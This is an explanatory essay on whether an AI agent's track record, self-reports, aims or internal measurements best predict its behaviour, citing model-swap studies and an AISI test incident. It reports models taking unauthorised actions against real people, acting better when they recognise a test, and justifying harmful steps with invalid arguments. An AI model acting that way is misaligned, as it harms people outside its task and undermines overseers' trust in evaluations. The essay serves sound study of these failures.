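Asking the updated agent how it will behave is a poor substitute for rerunning old jobs, though it is quicker. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose underlying model changes while their role description, memories and standing rules stay the same. They swapped between three open models in 5,760 runs covering 12 regulated fields. In each run, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a decision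 to make and pushed back on its choice.

Every model's stated commitment to the rules scored close to the maximum. Their decisions under pressure differed significantly between some pairs of models but not others. The role description and memories greatly improved compliance in one model and made hardly any difference in the other two. An employer who only interviewed the agent after a model swap would have concluded each time that nothing had changed.

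The same gap can appear when more is at stake. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, concerns a security test the institute ran in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often took an action that it called harmful when asked about it separately. Most of the other models they tested did the same.

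A short record can miss a problem. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model overstepped its task in nine of 43 runs of the original test. Someone who had watched only five runs would have had about a 30 per cent chance of seeing none of the nine. The rate also may not hold in ordinary use, because the testers had given the model internet access and switched off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models.

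Tests can also mislead when an agent recognises them. In simulated tasks, newer Anthropic models overstepped much less often than Mythos 5, but they wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Then only 30 of 300 tests without a failure are evidence about how it behaves in real work, which raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, the tests set no upper bound on that rate.

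Tests can also overstate how badly an agent will behave, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do if it believed the situation was real. But agents sometimes mistake real situations for simulations, so bad behaviour in a simulation is still a reason to worry.

### Whether aims or inner workings would predict better

Someone who knew how an agent worked might need a much shorter record of its behaviour to predict what it would do. The Uber test car delayed braking for a second after detecting an emergency. Years of uneventful driving might never have revealed this, but an engineer could have learned it from the design before the car was driven.

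Nobody can read a language model's behaviour from its design in this way, because the model learns it in training. But researchers can measure what happens inside the model, and Sheng and Lu used such measurements to try to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. They measured, among other things, how much the update had changed the model's internal representation of a question. No single measurement was best for every task. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Combining several measurements rarely improved on the best one. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and better methods may well do more. For now, such measurements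 can help a user decide which answers to check, but she still needs a record of right and wrong answers to know whether the measurements work.

Knowing an agent's aims would be most useful for predicting its behaviour in situations it has never met. In the simulated tasks of Järviniemi and colleagues, neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ever took the final and most serious step that the researchers were watching for. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mainly cited the limits of its task or the harm it might do, while GPT-5.5's mainly cited practical obstacles. If these were the real reasons, GPT-5.5 would be more likely than Opus 5.5 to take that step once the obstacles were gone.

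A more detailed record would also have distinguished the two models, because GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared for that final step and Opus 5.5 never did. Another advantage of the record is that it doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. Järviniemi and colleagues took the reasons from the models' own written reasoning, which they acknowledge they had no clear way to verify. They also found that models often used arguments that didn't follow from the evidence to justify going ahead. All the arguments they classed as clearly invalid favoured going ahead. A forecast based on an agent's stated aims would have the same bias.

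Even a correct account of an agent's aims doesn't show how competent the agent is. A robot that puts a worker's safety first can still hit a hand it doesn't detect.

Past behaviour can also give some warning of an agent's aims. Anthropic reviewed other security incidents involving its models and found two recurring faults. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. The company had already described milder forms of both faults in documents about earlier models. Readers of those documents could have expected trouble of this kind, though probably not its severity.

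Knowing how an agent works is perhaps most useful for deciding which parts of its record apply to a new job. On long jobs, for example, agents periodically replace the full history of their work with a summary, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The summary could leave out an important instruction. A user who knows this will see that 300 short jobs done without mistakes are weak evidence about a job long enough to need a summary. Before giving the agent her real inbox, she could have it sort a full-sized copy and check whether it still waits for her approval at the end.
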